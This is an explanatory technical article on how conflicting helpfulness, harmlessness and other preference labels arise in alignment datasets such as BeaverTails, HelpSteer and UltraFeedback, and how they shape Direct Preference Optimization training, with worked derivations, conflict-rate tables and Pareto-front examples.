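# Conflicting preference labels in alignment data: how they arise, what they do to direct preference training, and how Pareto-better responses are sought

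## Preference pairs, direct preference training and Pareto optimality

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. People or other models compare two responses to the same prompt, and training then makes the model more likely to write responses like the winner. Many datasets compare each pair separately on several qualities, called objectives, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, correctness and detail. The winner often differs from one objective to another, and training on all of them then pushes the model in opposite directions on the same two responses. Researchers have studied how common these conflicts are, how much damage they do and how to remedy them. Most of the experiments use open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and rely on other models to score the results.

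### Two labels for one pair

Suppose a user asks how to clear a badly blocked drain. One response describes several methods in detail, including a mixture of two cleaning products that gives off toxic gas. The other only advises calling a plumber. An annotator who judges only helpfulness will choose the first response and one who judges only harmlessness will choose the second, so their labels conflict even though neither annotator has made a mistake.

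*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of answers to provocative questions, labels helpfulness and harmlessness separately. It defines helpfulness as the quality, clarity and relevance of the information, whatever its risks. By that standard, step-by-step instructions for making methamphetamine count as helpful, though they count as extremely harmful on the other scale. The harmlessness rankings had to place any answer free of risk in all 14 of the dataset's harm categories above any answer with a risk in at least one.

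Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, write such data as records of the form

(x, y₋₁, y₁, p₁, …, p_N)

Here x is the prompt, and y₋₁ and y₁ are the two responses. Each label is −1 or +1, the index of the response preferred under that objective. If y₁ is the detailed drain answer, the helpfulness label is +1 and the harmlessness label is −1. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a label for a given objective. The pair is conflicting if the labels for at least two objectives differ, and agreeing if the labels for all objectives are the same. The conflict rate is the share of conflicting pairs among those labeled for all the objectives considered.

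This definition is coarse. With five objectives, a four-to-one split and a three-to-two split both count as conflicts, and 30 of the 32 possible label patterns are conflicting, compared with 2 of 4 for two objectives. Adding an objective can turn an agreeing pair into a conflicting one but never the reverse, so conflict rates are hard to compare across different numbers of objectives. The labels also don't record how much better one response is than the other, so they would be the same if the detailed answer were far more helpful and only slightly riskier.

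An annotator may also have no preference between two responses, which *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) represents with a third preference value, 0. The training method described below needs a winner, so Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, drop ties and compute the conflict rate only over pairs with a winner on both objectives. The rate would be lower if it were computed over all pairs, including ties.

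### Disagreement between people

Two people can also disagree about a single quality. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual votes behind two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators per pair had chosen the response they preferred overall; in HelpSteer2, three to five had scored each response for overall helpfulness. After excluding pairs on which everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference, the researchers found that annotators picked different winners in about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Most of these disagreements were matters of taste. In the samples that the researchers read by hand, response length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while factual errors or broken output played a part in only 14% and 24%.

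Such disagreement is about a single label. The usual practice is to take the majority vote, which hides the split. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models (models that learn to score responses from such labels) then favour one response about as firmly on split pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. A conflict between objectives would remain even if every annotator agreed, since they could all judge the detailed drain answer to be both the more helpful and the more dangerous.

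In real data, conflicting labels come from both real conflicts between objectives and labeling errors. Crowdworkers on BeaverTails agreed with one another on 62.39% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons. If two objectives always had the same true winner, and different annotators labeled each objective and erred independently at a constant rate, agreement this low would produce conflicting labels on roughly 38% of pairs. That figure is only an illustration, because BeaverTails has the same annotator rank the responses on both qualities. Still, noisy labels probably account for some part of any measured conflict rate.

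### From a label to a training loss

Training on comparisons requires a link between the quality of a response and the chance that it wins. The standard link is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Every response has a reward r(x, y), a number for its quality, and

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them. One reward function describes one objective. The drain pair has two objectives, so it needs two reward functions, and the reward difference between the responses is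 positive under one and negative under the other.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method, developers first fit a reward model to the labels. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the average reward of the language model, minus a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference model. The penalty is a constant, beta (β), times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the two models' probabilities lie apart. Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, skips both steps. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the known solution to the penalised problem. Writing π(y|x) for the probability that a model gives response y to prompt x, the best model for a reward r is

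π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The equation also runs backwards, a step that *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats as the heart of the method. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, far too expensive to compute. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, what remains is the DPO loss:

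Loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

Training minimises the average of this over the dataset. Each inner logarithm measures how far training has raised or lowered the log-probability of one response relative to the reference model. Multiplied by beta, it is the implicit reward of that response, so the language model also serves as a reward model. The difference between the two implicit rewards is the margin. The function σ converts the margin into the Bradley-Terry probability of the observed label, and the negative logarithm converts that probability into a penalty, which approaches zero as the probability approaches one.

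Training on the drain pair, with its helpfulness label and a beta of 0.1, starts with the model equal to the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the detailed answer by 5 and lowers that of the cautious answer by 5, the implicit rewards become +0.5 and −0.5, the margin rises to 1 and the loss falls to 0.31.

The gradient update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of β·σ(−margin). Leaving β aside, that weight is 0.5 at the start of training, when the margin is 0, then 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.73 at a margin of −1, so pairs that the model orders wrongly count for more. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without the weighting can make the model degenerate. The loss doesn't fix the absolute probabilities, so it can also fall when both responses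 become less likely, provided the rejected one's log-probability drops further.

Beta controls how far a preference of a given strength moves the model. At the optimum, a reward lead of 1 corresponds to a gap of 1/beta between the two responses' log-ratios. Training therefore multiplies the odds of the better response against the worse by about 2.7 when beta is 1 and by about 22,000 when beta is 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in one experiment. Li and colleagues settled on 0.1, as did Tsoi and Dönmez.

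The reference model is normally produced by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. Tsoi and Dönmez use it as the starting point of every run, the anchor in the loss and the baseline for comparing scores afterwards. Where no such model is available, Rafailov and colleagues make one by fine-tuning on the preferred responses. With several objectives, it is unclear which responses count as preferred. In one of their studies, Tsoi and Dönmez fine-tuned on the responses that won on helpfulness, while Li and colleagues used all the responses. The choice may favour one objective before preference training begins.

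The DPO loss uses one preference label per pair. Multi-objective versions of DPO combine several such losses, or the models trained with them, weighting each objective by its importance.

### Ranking responses on two objectives

When each response has two scores, "better" no longer gives a complete ranking. The table below extends the drain example with invented scores from 0 to 10.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Dominating responses | Score at equal weights | Score at 0.9 helpfulness, 0.1 harmlessness |
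|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: detailed but risky (original) | 6 | 2 | C, D | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| B: safe but thin (original) | 2 | 6 | C, D | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| C: two safe methods, briefly explained | 7 | 7 | D | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| D: several safe methods, fully explained | 8 | 8 | none | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| E: exhaustive, toxic mixture included | 10 | 1 | none | 5.5 | 9.1 |

One option dominates another if it scores at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives this definition, and *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) traces it to work by Pareto in 1896. An option is Pareto-optimal within a set if nothing in the set dominates it, and the Pareto-optimal options form the Pareto front. Here the front consists of D and E, which dominance alone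 does not rank.

Preference weights provide the missing ranking. Each objective's weight is its share of importance, and the weights sum to one. A response's weighted score is the sum of its score on each objective times that objective's weight. D has the higher weighted score when the weight on helpfulness is below about 0.78, and E has the higher score above that.

Weighted sums can miss part of a Pareto front. Neither D nor E would dominate a sixth response that scored 9 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, yet at every weight one of them would have a higher weighted score. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) constructs a similar example, in which no choice of weights recovers all the Pareto-optimal options. A model that randomly answers with D half the time and E half the time would dominate the sixth response on average, with mean scores of 9 and 4.5. Hayes and colleagues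 note that people may reject such mixtures where single outcomes matter, as patients would if a doctor chose their medicine at random. The user with the blocked drain likewise receives only one of the two answers.

Li and colleagues call a response "Pareto-optimal" if it scores higher than both originals on every objective. "Dominating" is a clearer name for such responses, which their training method, SIPO, uses. Response C dominates A and B, but it is not Pareto-optimal in the ordinary sense, because D is better still. Response E is Pareto-optimal within the table, since nothing there dominates it, but it does not dominate the originals, because it is less safe than either. A scorer for each objective is enough to check whether a response dominates two given texts, whereas showing that it is Pareto-optimal among all possible responses would require ruling out every other text that anyone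 could write.

### Fronts of models

Models can also lie on a Pareto front, where their scores are averages over many prompts. A model may write dominating responses to most of its training prompts and still lie inside the front if some other attainable model has higher averages on both objectives. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead defines dominance between two settings of a model's parameters by their losses, where lower is better. A low DPO loss on a fixed set of pairs does not guarantee that the model will write high-scoring responses, so a model can be Pareto-optimal by its losses but not by its scores.

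*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines a theoretical front with one ideal model for each choice of preference weights. Each ideal model maximises the weighted reward minus a penalty, scaled by beta, for moving away from the reference model. A smaller beta allows higher rewards, but a plot of two rewards does not show how far each model has moved from the reference model.

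Researchers can only approximate the front, and Zhou and colleagues call the approximation the empirical front. Researchers choose a few weights; Li and colleagues use six, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. They produce a model for each weight by training it or, in methods that need less computation, by averaging the parameters of existing models. Every model then answers the same held-out prompts, and a separate reward model for each objective, or one with several outputs, scores the answers. Each language model is plotted as a point by its average scores on the two objectives, and the line through the points is the empirical front.

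One front lies outside another if every point on the inner front is dominated by some point on the outer one. Suppose one method yields models at (2, 6), (4, 5) and (6, 2), and a second yields (3, 7), (5, 6) and (7, 3). The second method's front lies outside the first's, so its best model scores higher whatever the weights. A third method, at (1, 7), (4, 4.5) and (7, 1), reaches further than the first at both ends but is lower in the middle, so neither of these two fronts lies outside the other. The first method has the better weighted score at equal weights, and the third does when one objective counts for much more than the other. Whole fronts have to be compared because the same nominal weight can give quite different trade-offs under two methods.

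The points on each front are estimates, so a narrow gap between two fronts may be due to chance. Li and colleagues tested on 500 questions for BeaverTails and 188 for HelpSteer, a dataset with human scores on five qualities. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model once, with a single random seed.

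## How often objectives disagree, and why

Published conflict rates range from under 3% to over 77%, depending on the prompts, the judges and how researchers count conflicts. Most of the rates come from four datasets: BeaverTails, HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and a set of Reddit summaries.

### The four datasets

Ji and colleagues built BeaverTails from the opening questions of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving harmful answers. For the first release, which had about 30,000 question-answer pairs, an early open chat model called Alpaca-7B wrote several answers to each question. More than 70 crowdworkers with college-level education first marked each answer safe or unsafe, and they marked 57% unsafe. They then saw the answers to each question side by side, with the safety marks, and ranked them once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

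Most training experiments use a subset of 10,000 pairs, which Li and colleagues call BeaverTails-10K and Tsoi and Dönmez call PKU-SafeRLHF-10K. For some experiments, Zhou and colleagues replaced the human labels in a subset of that size with labels from two reward models, so a conflict rate measured on the human labels may not apply to those experiments.

HelpSteer contains scores rather than rankings like those in BeaverTails. For *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected 10,459 prompts, many of them requests to summarise, rewrite or answer questions about a text. One 43-billion-parameter model wrote four responses to each. About 200 annotators in the United States, hired through the data-labeling company Scale AI, scored every response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity (the amount of detail). They scored each response on its own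 because the number of pairwise comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses. After quality checks, 37,120 scored responses remained. Researchers who need preference pairs have to derive them from the scores, preferring the higher-scoring response and treating equal scores as a tie.

For *UltraFeedback* (2023), GPT-4 judged four responses to each of 63,967 instructions. It scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a critique of it. GPT-4 saw all four responses together, which was meant to keep the scores consistent. Wang and colleagues had avoided such labels for HelpSteer because GPT-4's biases as an annotator were unclear and nobody had checked its scores against human judgment.

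Stiennon and colleagues released the Reddit data in 2020. It contains pairs of summaries of the same post, with a human choice of the better one. That single choice reflects coherence, accuracy and coverage. Chen and colleagues added conciseness as a second objective by labeling the shorter summary in each pair as the winner, without asking annotators.

### Measured conflict rates

The table gives the rates from three papers, with the rate that unrelated labels would produce for the same number of objectives.

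| Dataset | Objectives | Pairs counted | Conflict rate | Rate for unrelated labels | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | helpfulness, harmlessness | not stated | 53.83% | 50% | Li and colleagues |
| HelpSteer | three | not stated | 11.86% | 75% | Li and colleagues |
| HelpSteer | four | not stated | 15.89% | 87.5% | Li and colleagues |
| HelpSteer | all five | not stated | 17.94% | 93.75% | Li and colleagues |
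| HelpSteer | helpfulness, correctness | 21,184 | 2.7% | 50% | Tsoi and Dönmez |
| HelpSteer | helpfulness, coherence | 16,340 | 6.7% | 50% | Tsoi and Dönmez |
| HelpSteer | helpfulness, complexity | 11,256 | 20.2% | 50% | Tsoi and Dönmez |
| HelpSteer | helpfulness, verbosity | 15,663 | 22.6% | 50% | Tsoi and Dönmez |
| HelpSteer | helpfulness, verbosity reversed | 15,663 | 77.4% | 50% | Tsoi and Dönmez |
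| UltraFeedback | helpfulness, instruction-following | 216,157 | 16.4% | 50% | Tsoi and Dönmez |
| UltraFeedback | helpfulness, honesty | 182,000 | 18.1% | 50% | Tsoi and Dönmez |
| UltraFeedback | helpfulness, truthfulness | 164,654 | 19.2% | 50% | Tsoi and Dönmez |
| Reddit summaries | quality, conciseness | 92,858 | 60% | 50% | Chen and colleagues |

### What chance alone would produce

Two labels that have nothing to do with each other still agree half the time by luck, provided that each picks the first and the second response equally often. With K unrelated objectives, the probability that all of them pick the first response is 2^(−K), and the probability that all pick the second is the same. They therefore conflict on a share

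1 − 2^(1−K)

of pairs, which is 75% for three objectives and 93.75% for five.

If two objectives have balanced labels and conflict at rate c, the correlation between their labels is 1 − 2c. This is +1 if the labels always agree, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are always opposed. The BeaverTails rate of 53.83% gives a correlation of −0.08, so knowing the winner on helpfulness barely helps predict the winner on harmlessness. Li and colleagues instead read that rate as evidence that the two objectives are strongly at odds. The correlation is −0.20 for the Reddit data, +0.55 for helpfulness and verbosity in HelpSteer, and +0.95 for helpfulness and correctness.

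The conflict rates for three or more HelpSteer objectives are also far below chance. They rise only from 11.86% to 17.94% as objectives are added, whereas the rates for unrelated labels would rise from 75% to 93.75%.

An overall conflict rate near 50% can hide a strong pattern. If two objectives always conflicted on half of the prompts and always agreed on the other half, the rate would be 50% and the overall correlation zero, but the labels would be perfectly correlated within each half, negatively in the first and positively in the second. Even when the correlation is low, the conflicting pairs remain in the training data. More than half of the BeaverTails pairs have opposite labels, though that share may or may not predict how well training goes.

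The conflict rate also depends on whether developers want more or less of a quality. If the longer response in a pair is also the more helpful one, the objectives agree for a developer who wants detail and conflict for one who wants brevity. Reversing one of two objectives therefore turns a rate of c into 1 − c, which is how the same HelpSteer scores yield both 22.6% and 77.4%. Likewise, the Reddit rate would be 40% if the second objective were length instead of conciseness.

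### Ties and other counting choices

Tsoi and Dönmez leave out ties, so their 22.6% conflict rate for helpfulness and verbosity is based on 15,663 pairs, of which about 3,540 conflict. Those conflicts make up only about 7% of the 48,888 pairs in their HelpSteer training split, assuming the split includes ties. That seems likely, because their UltraFeedback splits contain 383,796 pairs, almost exactly six per instruction, which is the number of pairs that four responses can form.

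Counting tied pairs can change which objective conflicts with helpfulness most often. Among untied UltraFeedback pairs, instruction-following conflicts with helpfulness least often. Across all training pairs, it conflicts most often, at about 10.3%, compared with 9.5% for honesty and 9.2% for truthfulness, because fewer of its pairs are tied. The rate over untied pairs shows how closely two sets of verdicts match, while the rate over all pairs better indicates how much of a dataset carries opposite labels.

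Length limits also affect conflict rates. When Tsoi and Dönmez cut the maximum training length from 2,048 tokens (word fragments) to 512, only about a third of the HelpSteer pairs remained, and the conflict rate fell from 22.6% to 15.9% for verbosity and from 20.2% to 14.8% for complexity. The UltraFeedback rates changed by less than one percentage point.

These choices probably explain a mismatch in the table. The five HelpSteer objectives include helpfulness and verbosity, so over the same pairs the conflict rate for all five could not be lower than the 22.6% for those two, but Li and colleagues report 17.94%. They do not state how they counted ties. They may have kept tied pairs in the total, or required a winner on all five objectives, which could favour pairs with one clearly better response. They may also have applied the 512-token limit they used when preparing their training data.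 At that limit, the rate for helpfulness and verbosity alone is 15.9%, which is consistent with 17.94% for all five.

The HelpSteer results for SIPO may come from data with far more conflict than HelpSteer itself contains. For the experiments on correctness and verbosity, Li and colleagues dropped tied and overlong pairs and kept 970 for training. They also report using 582 conflicting HelpSteer samples when they generated new responses. That is exactly 60% of 970, more than three times the conflict rate they give for all five objectives. In a separate experiment they built subsets with 0%, 30%, 60% and 90% conflicting pairs, so the 970 pairs may be the 60% subset, though they do not say so. The small size of the set supports this reading, since Tsoi and Dönmez found 5,654 untied pairs for helpfulness and verbosity at the same token limit.

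### Where the conflicts come from

The objectives conflict on some prompts, such as Chen and colleagues' example of a request for bomb-making instructions. Such prompts are common in BeaverTails because its questions were written to provoke harmful answers, whereas a request to summarise an article rarely forces a choice between helping the user and avoiding harm. But even a provocative question can have an answer that does both. One of Li and colleagues' examples is a question about when it is okay to slap a woman, which can be answered well with a firm "never" and advice on handling anger.

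Conflict also depends on which responses are available. The drain pair would no longer conflict if a full explanation of several safe methods replaced the cautious answer. Such alternatives are more likely to be missing when all the responses come from a single source. All the answers in the first BeaverTails release came from Alpaca-7B, and although Ji and colleagues used settings that encourage varied output, more than half of the answers were unsafe. When a model's answers differ mainly in how far they go along with a risky request, the more helpful answer will usually be the more harmful one, whereas a more competent answer tends to be preferred on every objective if competence is the main difference.

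The relation between two objectives can change considerably from one dataset to the next. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness scores fell from 0.26 in the original HelpSteer to 0.06 in the new dataset, while the correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose from 0.85 to 0.94. It attributes these changes to new annotators who were less swayed by length and complexity. The responses also changed from mostly terse to a mixture of short and long, which may have contributed. These correlations do not convert directly into conflict rates, because they compare scores across different prompts, whereas a conflict concerns two responses to the same prompt, with ties left out. In the original HelpSteer, for example, verbosity and helpfulness have a score correlation of 0.26 but a label correlation of 0.55.

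The instructions to annotators can create or prevent conflicts. In BeaverTails, annotators judge helpfulness without considering risk. If Ji and colleagues had told them to treat dangerous advice as unhelpful, many conflicts would have disappeared, even with the same prompts and answers. Their rule that every safe answer must outrank every unsafe one on harmlessness creates conflicts. A curt refusal ranks above a thorough answer with one minor risk on harmlessness, but the thorough answer will often win on helpfulness.

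HelpSteer's helpfulness score is an overall judgment, and Wang and colleagues chose the other four qualities as components of it. Together those four account for 73% of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness is one of the main components, so the 2.7% conflict rate between helpfulness and correctness gives little reason to expect independently defined objectives to conflict as rarely.

Length also causes conflicts, and in the Reddit data it explains all of them. The shorter summary wins on conciseness by definition, so a pair conflicts whenever people preferred the longer one, which they did in about 60% of pairs. That preference may be reasonable, because a longer summary can cover more of the post.

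Two objectives will disagree less often in the labels if both favour length. Song's (2026) survey of how developers build alignment data, *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, lists a preference for longer responses among the known biases of language models as judges. Tsoi and Dönmez suggest that GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback may follow length more closely than the human scores in HelpSteer do, but they report no measurements of this. If a judge gives a long answer extra credit for both honesty and helpfulness, the two labels will agree even if that answer is the less honest of the pair. If GPT-4 did this, the UltraFeedback rates of 16% to 19% may understate how often the objectives disagree.

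Labeling errors probably add conflicts to datasets other than BeaverTails. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, used an independent reward model to check the preferred responses in several open datasets. In UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and two others, its judgments matched the recorded preference in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The researchers suggest that some preferences are arbitrary or concern nearly identical responses. The reward model also makes mistakes, so the remaining 20% to 30% is not an error rate for the labels. Human raters are an imperfect standard too, and Song notes that they often agree too little on complex reasoning and coding tasks.

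Even fairly small labeling errors can produce many conflicts. If two objectives always have the same true winner and each label is independently wrong with probability e, the labels conflict on a share 2e(1 − e) of pairs, which is 18% when e is 10%. UltraFeedback's conflict rates are about that high, so noise alone could in principle explain them. But errors are not always independent. If they were, the 2.7% conflict rate between helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer would require each label to be wrong at most 1.4% of the time, which is implausibly accurate for human ratings. The rate is probably so low because an annotator who misjudges a response marks it down on both scales, and because leaving out ties removes many of the close comparisons.

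Independent labelling errors push the observed conflict rate towards 50%, whether the real rate is higher or lower. On BeaverTails, such errors could produce a rate of about 38% even if no pairs really conflicted, and would limit it to about 62% even if all of them did. The observed rate of 53.83% would then mean that about two thirds of pairs really conflict. If errors always flipped both labels together, they would not change whether a pair conflicts, so the real rate would also be 53.83%. The same annotators ranked the answers on both qualities, so their errors probably coincide to some extent, which would put the real rate between 53.83% and about two thirds.

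## What a conflicting pair does to the training signal

A conflicting pair enters DPO training as two opposite labels on the same two responses. How much the labels' effects cancel out depends on how the training method combines the objectives. Loss weighting adds up the objectives' losses. DPO soups trains a separate model for each objective and averages their parameters. MODPO trains on the labels for one objective and uses a reward model for the other to adjust the loss.

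### One pair, one direction

The margin normally runs from the preferred response to the rejected one, which is ambiguous when the labels differ. It is easier to measure it always from the same side. In the drain example, let s be the margin of the detailed answer y₁ over the cautious answer y₋₁, and let q = σ(s) be the probability that the model assigns to a win for the detailed answer. Let t be 1 if an objective prefers the detailed answer and 0 if it prefers the cautious one. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, write the DPO loss in this form:

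Loss = −t log q − (1 − t) log(1 − q)

Its gradient, the list of slopes with respect to the model's parameters, is

gradient = (q − t) · h, with h = β (∇log π(y₁|x) − ∇log π(y₋₁|x))

The vector h depends on the two responses and the current model, but not on the label. The gradients of all objectives for this pair therefore lie along a single line and differ only in the factor q − t. This factor is q − 1 for helpfulness, which is always negative, and q for harmlessness, which is always positive. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the two labels push them in opposite directions along h.

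The pushes are equally strong only when the margin is 0, as it is at the start of training. At a margin of 1, the helpfulness push has a strength of 0.27 and the harmlessness push 0.73.

The gradient also involves only these two texts. A third answer that explained several safe methods would be better than both, but neither label on the drain pair provides any information about it.

### Loss weighting and its soft label

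Loss weighting is the simplest way to train on both labels. Zhou and colleagues used it as a baseline, mixing the two objectives' datasets and minimising w₁L₁ + w₂L₂. Here L₁ and L₂ are the DPO losses for the two objectives, and w₁ and w₂ are the preference weights. Each choice of weights requires a separate training run.

Li and colleagues use this method to explain the harm from conflicts. They correctly say that the two losses on a conflicting pair push the model in opposite directions, but they also write that the losses are negatives of each other, L₁ = −L₂. This equation cannot hold because a DPO loss is always positive. The correct relation is L₁ = L₂ − s, where s is the margin. At a margin of 1, for example, the two losses are 0.31 and 1.31.

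The difference matters for what training does. If the losses really were negatives, they would cancel completely at equal weights, and the pair would have no effect at any point in training. At weights of 0.51 and 0.49 they would leave 0.02 · L₁, an ordinary DPO loss on a smaller scale, and training would raise the margin without limit. The actual weighted loss on a conflicting pair is

w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ = −w₁ log q − w₂ log(1 − q)

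This is the loss for a single soft label, one that gives the detailed answer a win with probability w₁ instead of 1 or 0. Its gradient is (q − w₁) · h, which is zero when q equals w₁. The margin at that point is

s = log(w₁ / w₂)

The loss on a conflicting pair is lowest at a margin of 0 when the two objectives have equal weight, and at a margin of 1.39 when helpfulness is weighted 0.8 and harmlessness 0.2. Agreeing pairs have no best margin, because a larger margin always lowers their loss.

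With more than two objectives, the soft label is the total weight of the objectives that prefer y₁. Five equally weighted objectives that split four to one produce a target margin of 1.39, and a three-to-two split produces 0.41. Loss weighting therefore gives different target margins to two splits that a conflict rate counts the same way.

A margin of 0 means that the odds between the two answers are the same as in the reference model. At equal weights, a conflicting pair therefore trains the model to keep the reference model's ranking. That ranking may already favour helpfulness if the reference model was trained on the responses that won on helpfulness, as in one of the studies by Tsoi and Dönmez.

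A conflicting pair that contributes nothing to the first training step can still restrain the model once other pairs have moved it. Suppose agreeing pairs elsewhere in the data make the model more inclined to give detailed answers, and the margin on the drain pair rises to 1. The helpfulness and harmlessness pushes no longer balance, and at equal weights they leave a net pull of 0.23 back towards 0. At a margin of 3, the pull is 0.45.

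### Agreeing and conflicting pairs in the same batch

Training averages gradients over a batch of pairs. At the start, every margin is 0 and every q is 0.5, so switching a label reverses a pair's gradient without changing its length. Let A be the contribution of the agreeing pairs to the batch gradient, which is the same for both objectives. Let C be the contribution of the conflicting pairs to the helpfulness gradient. Their contribution to the harmlessness gradient is −C, so

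helpfulness gradient = A + C

harmlessness gradient = A − C

weighted gradient = A + (w₁ − w₂) C

When the two opposing labels have equal weights, the contribution from conflicting pairs (C) cancels and only the contribution from agreeing pairs (A) remains, so the first training step goes in the same direction as it would if the developers had deleted every conflicting pair. At weights of 0.8 and 0.2, 60% of C remains.

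Two gradients oppose each other when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, which makes their dot product negative. The dot product of A + C and A − C is |A|² − |C|², so the objectives' gradients oppose each other only if C is longer than A.

The conflict rate alone does not determine whether the agreeing or the conflicting pairs' gradients have the longer sum, because the length of each sum also depends on how closely its gradients align. Suppose a batch has 100 pairs, each with a gradient of length 1. If the 40 agreeing pairs' gradients all point the same way, their sum has length 40. If the 60 conflicting pairs' gradients are all at right angles to one another, their sum has length √60, or about 7.7. The two objectives' gradients then nearly coincide despite a conflict rate of 60%. If instead 10 conflicting pairs' gradients all point the same way and 90 agreeing pairs' gradients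 are at right angles to one another, the conflicting sum has length 10 and the agreeing sum about 9.5. The objectives' gradients then oppose each other slightly, even though the conflict rate is only 10%.

Conflicting pairs in BeaverTails could plausibly reinforce one another, with most helpfulness labels pushing towards compliance with risky requests and most harmlessness labels pushing against it. Conflicts caused by labeling errors have no such shared pattern, so they should partly cancel out.

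A weighted step need not harm either objective, even when their gradients are opposed. Suppose A has length 3, C has length 4 and they are at right angles. Each objective's gradient then has length 5, and the two gradients are 106 degrees apart. The table gives the initial change in each loss, per unit of step size, for steps along different gradients.

| Step along | Change in helpfulness loss | Change in harmlessness loss |
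|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness gradient only | −25 | +7 |
| Weighted gradient, 0.8 and 0.2 | −18.6 | +0.6 |
| Weighted gradient, equal weights | −9 | −9 |
| Harmlessness gradient only | +7 | −25 |

The equal-weight step lowers both losses because both gradients share the part A. It would raise one only if C had a component along A longer than A itself. Chen and colleagues argue that when gradients are opposed, a weighted loss necessarily favours some objectives at the expense of others. In this example, that is true at weights of 0.8 and 0.2 but not at equal weights. This fits their observation on the Reddit summaries that loss weighting with unequal weights generally improved the more heavily weighted objective and worsened the other. They designed a correction to the combined gradient for such cases.

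The symmetry between C and −C is exact only at the start of training. As the model learns the agreeing pairs, q − t approaches 0 for each of them and A shrinks. On a conflicting pair, q − t cannot approach 0 for both objectives because, as Vu and colleagues point out, the model cannot agree with both sides. With labels of 0 and 1, at least one objective's push always has a strength of 0.5 or more. The objectives' gradients therefore tend to become more opposed during training.

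Training with a weighted sum of the two losses converges when the weighted gradients add up to zero. Unless both gradients are zero, they must then point in exactly opposite directions, and no small step can lower both losses. Chen and colleagues call such a point Pareto-critical. Opposed gradients late in training are therefore a normal sign that the model has reached a trade-off, and they occur at good trade-offs as well as bad ones.

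### What binary labels lose

The soft label depends only on the weights and on which response is preferred under each objective, not on how strong each preference is. To see why this is a problem, suppose we knew the true rewards, and the detailed answer scored 1 higher on helpfulness and 4 lower on harmlessness.

In the ideal model for a given set of preference weights, the margin between two responses equals the difference between their weighted rewards. At equal weights, the margin is 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · (−4) = −1.5, which clearly favors the cautious answer.

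Loss weighting with one label per objective aims for a margin of 0 if the labels conflict. It does better if the pair receives many labels, because annotators sometimes pick the response with the lower reward, and how often they do so reveals the size of the gap. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 1 wins 73.1% of helpfulness labels and a deficit of 4 wins 1.8% of harmlessness labels. Vu and colleagues show that the average gradient for an objective is zero when q equals the probability of its label. With two weighted objectives, the combined gradient is zero when q equals the weighted average of the two probabilities:

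q = 0.5 · 0.731 + 0.5 · 0.018 = 0.375

That corresponds to a margin of about −0.51, a third of the ideal. Loss weighting averages the probabilities of winning, but the weighted objective requires averaging the rewards. Because σ flattens for large gaps, averaging after applying it discards most of the information about strong preferences.

| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Reward gaps (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Ideal margin | Loss weighting with many labels |
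|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | +0.2, −0.8 | −0.30 | −0.28 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | +1, −4 | −1.50 | −0.51 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | +1, −10 | −4.50 | −0.55 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | +1, −4 | −0.50 | +0.07 |

The two kinds of averaging nearly agree for weak preferences but diverge for strong ones, where making the detailed answer far more dangerous barely changes the result of loss weighting. With a helpfulness lead of 1 and equal weights, the margin stays above about −0.55 however dangerous the detailed answer is. With unequal weights, the margin can even have the wrong sign. In the last row, loss weighting slightly favours the detailed answer, although the weighted reward favours the cautious one.

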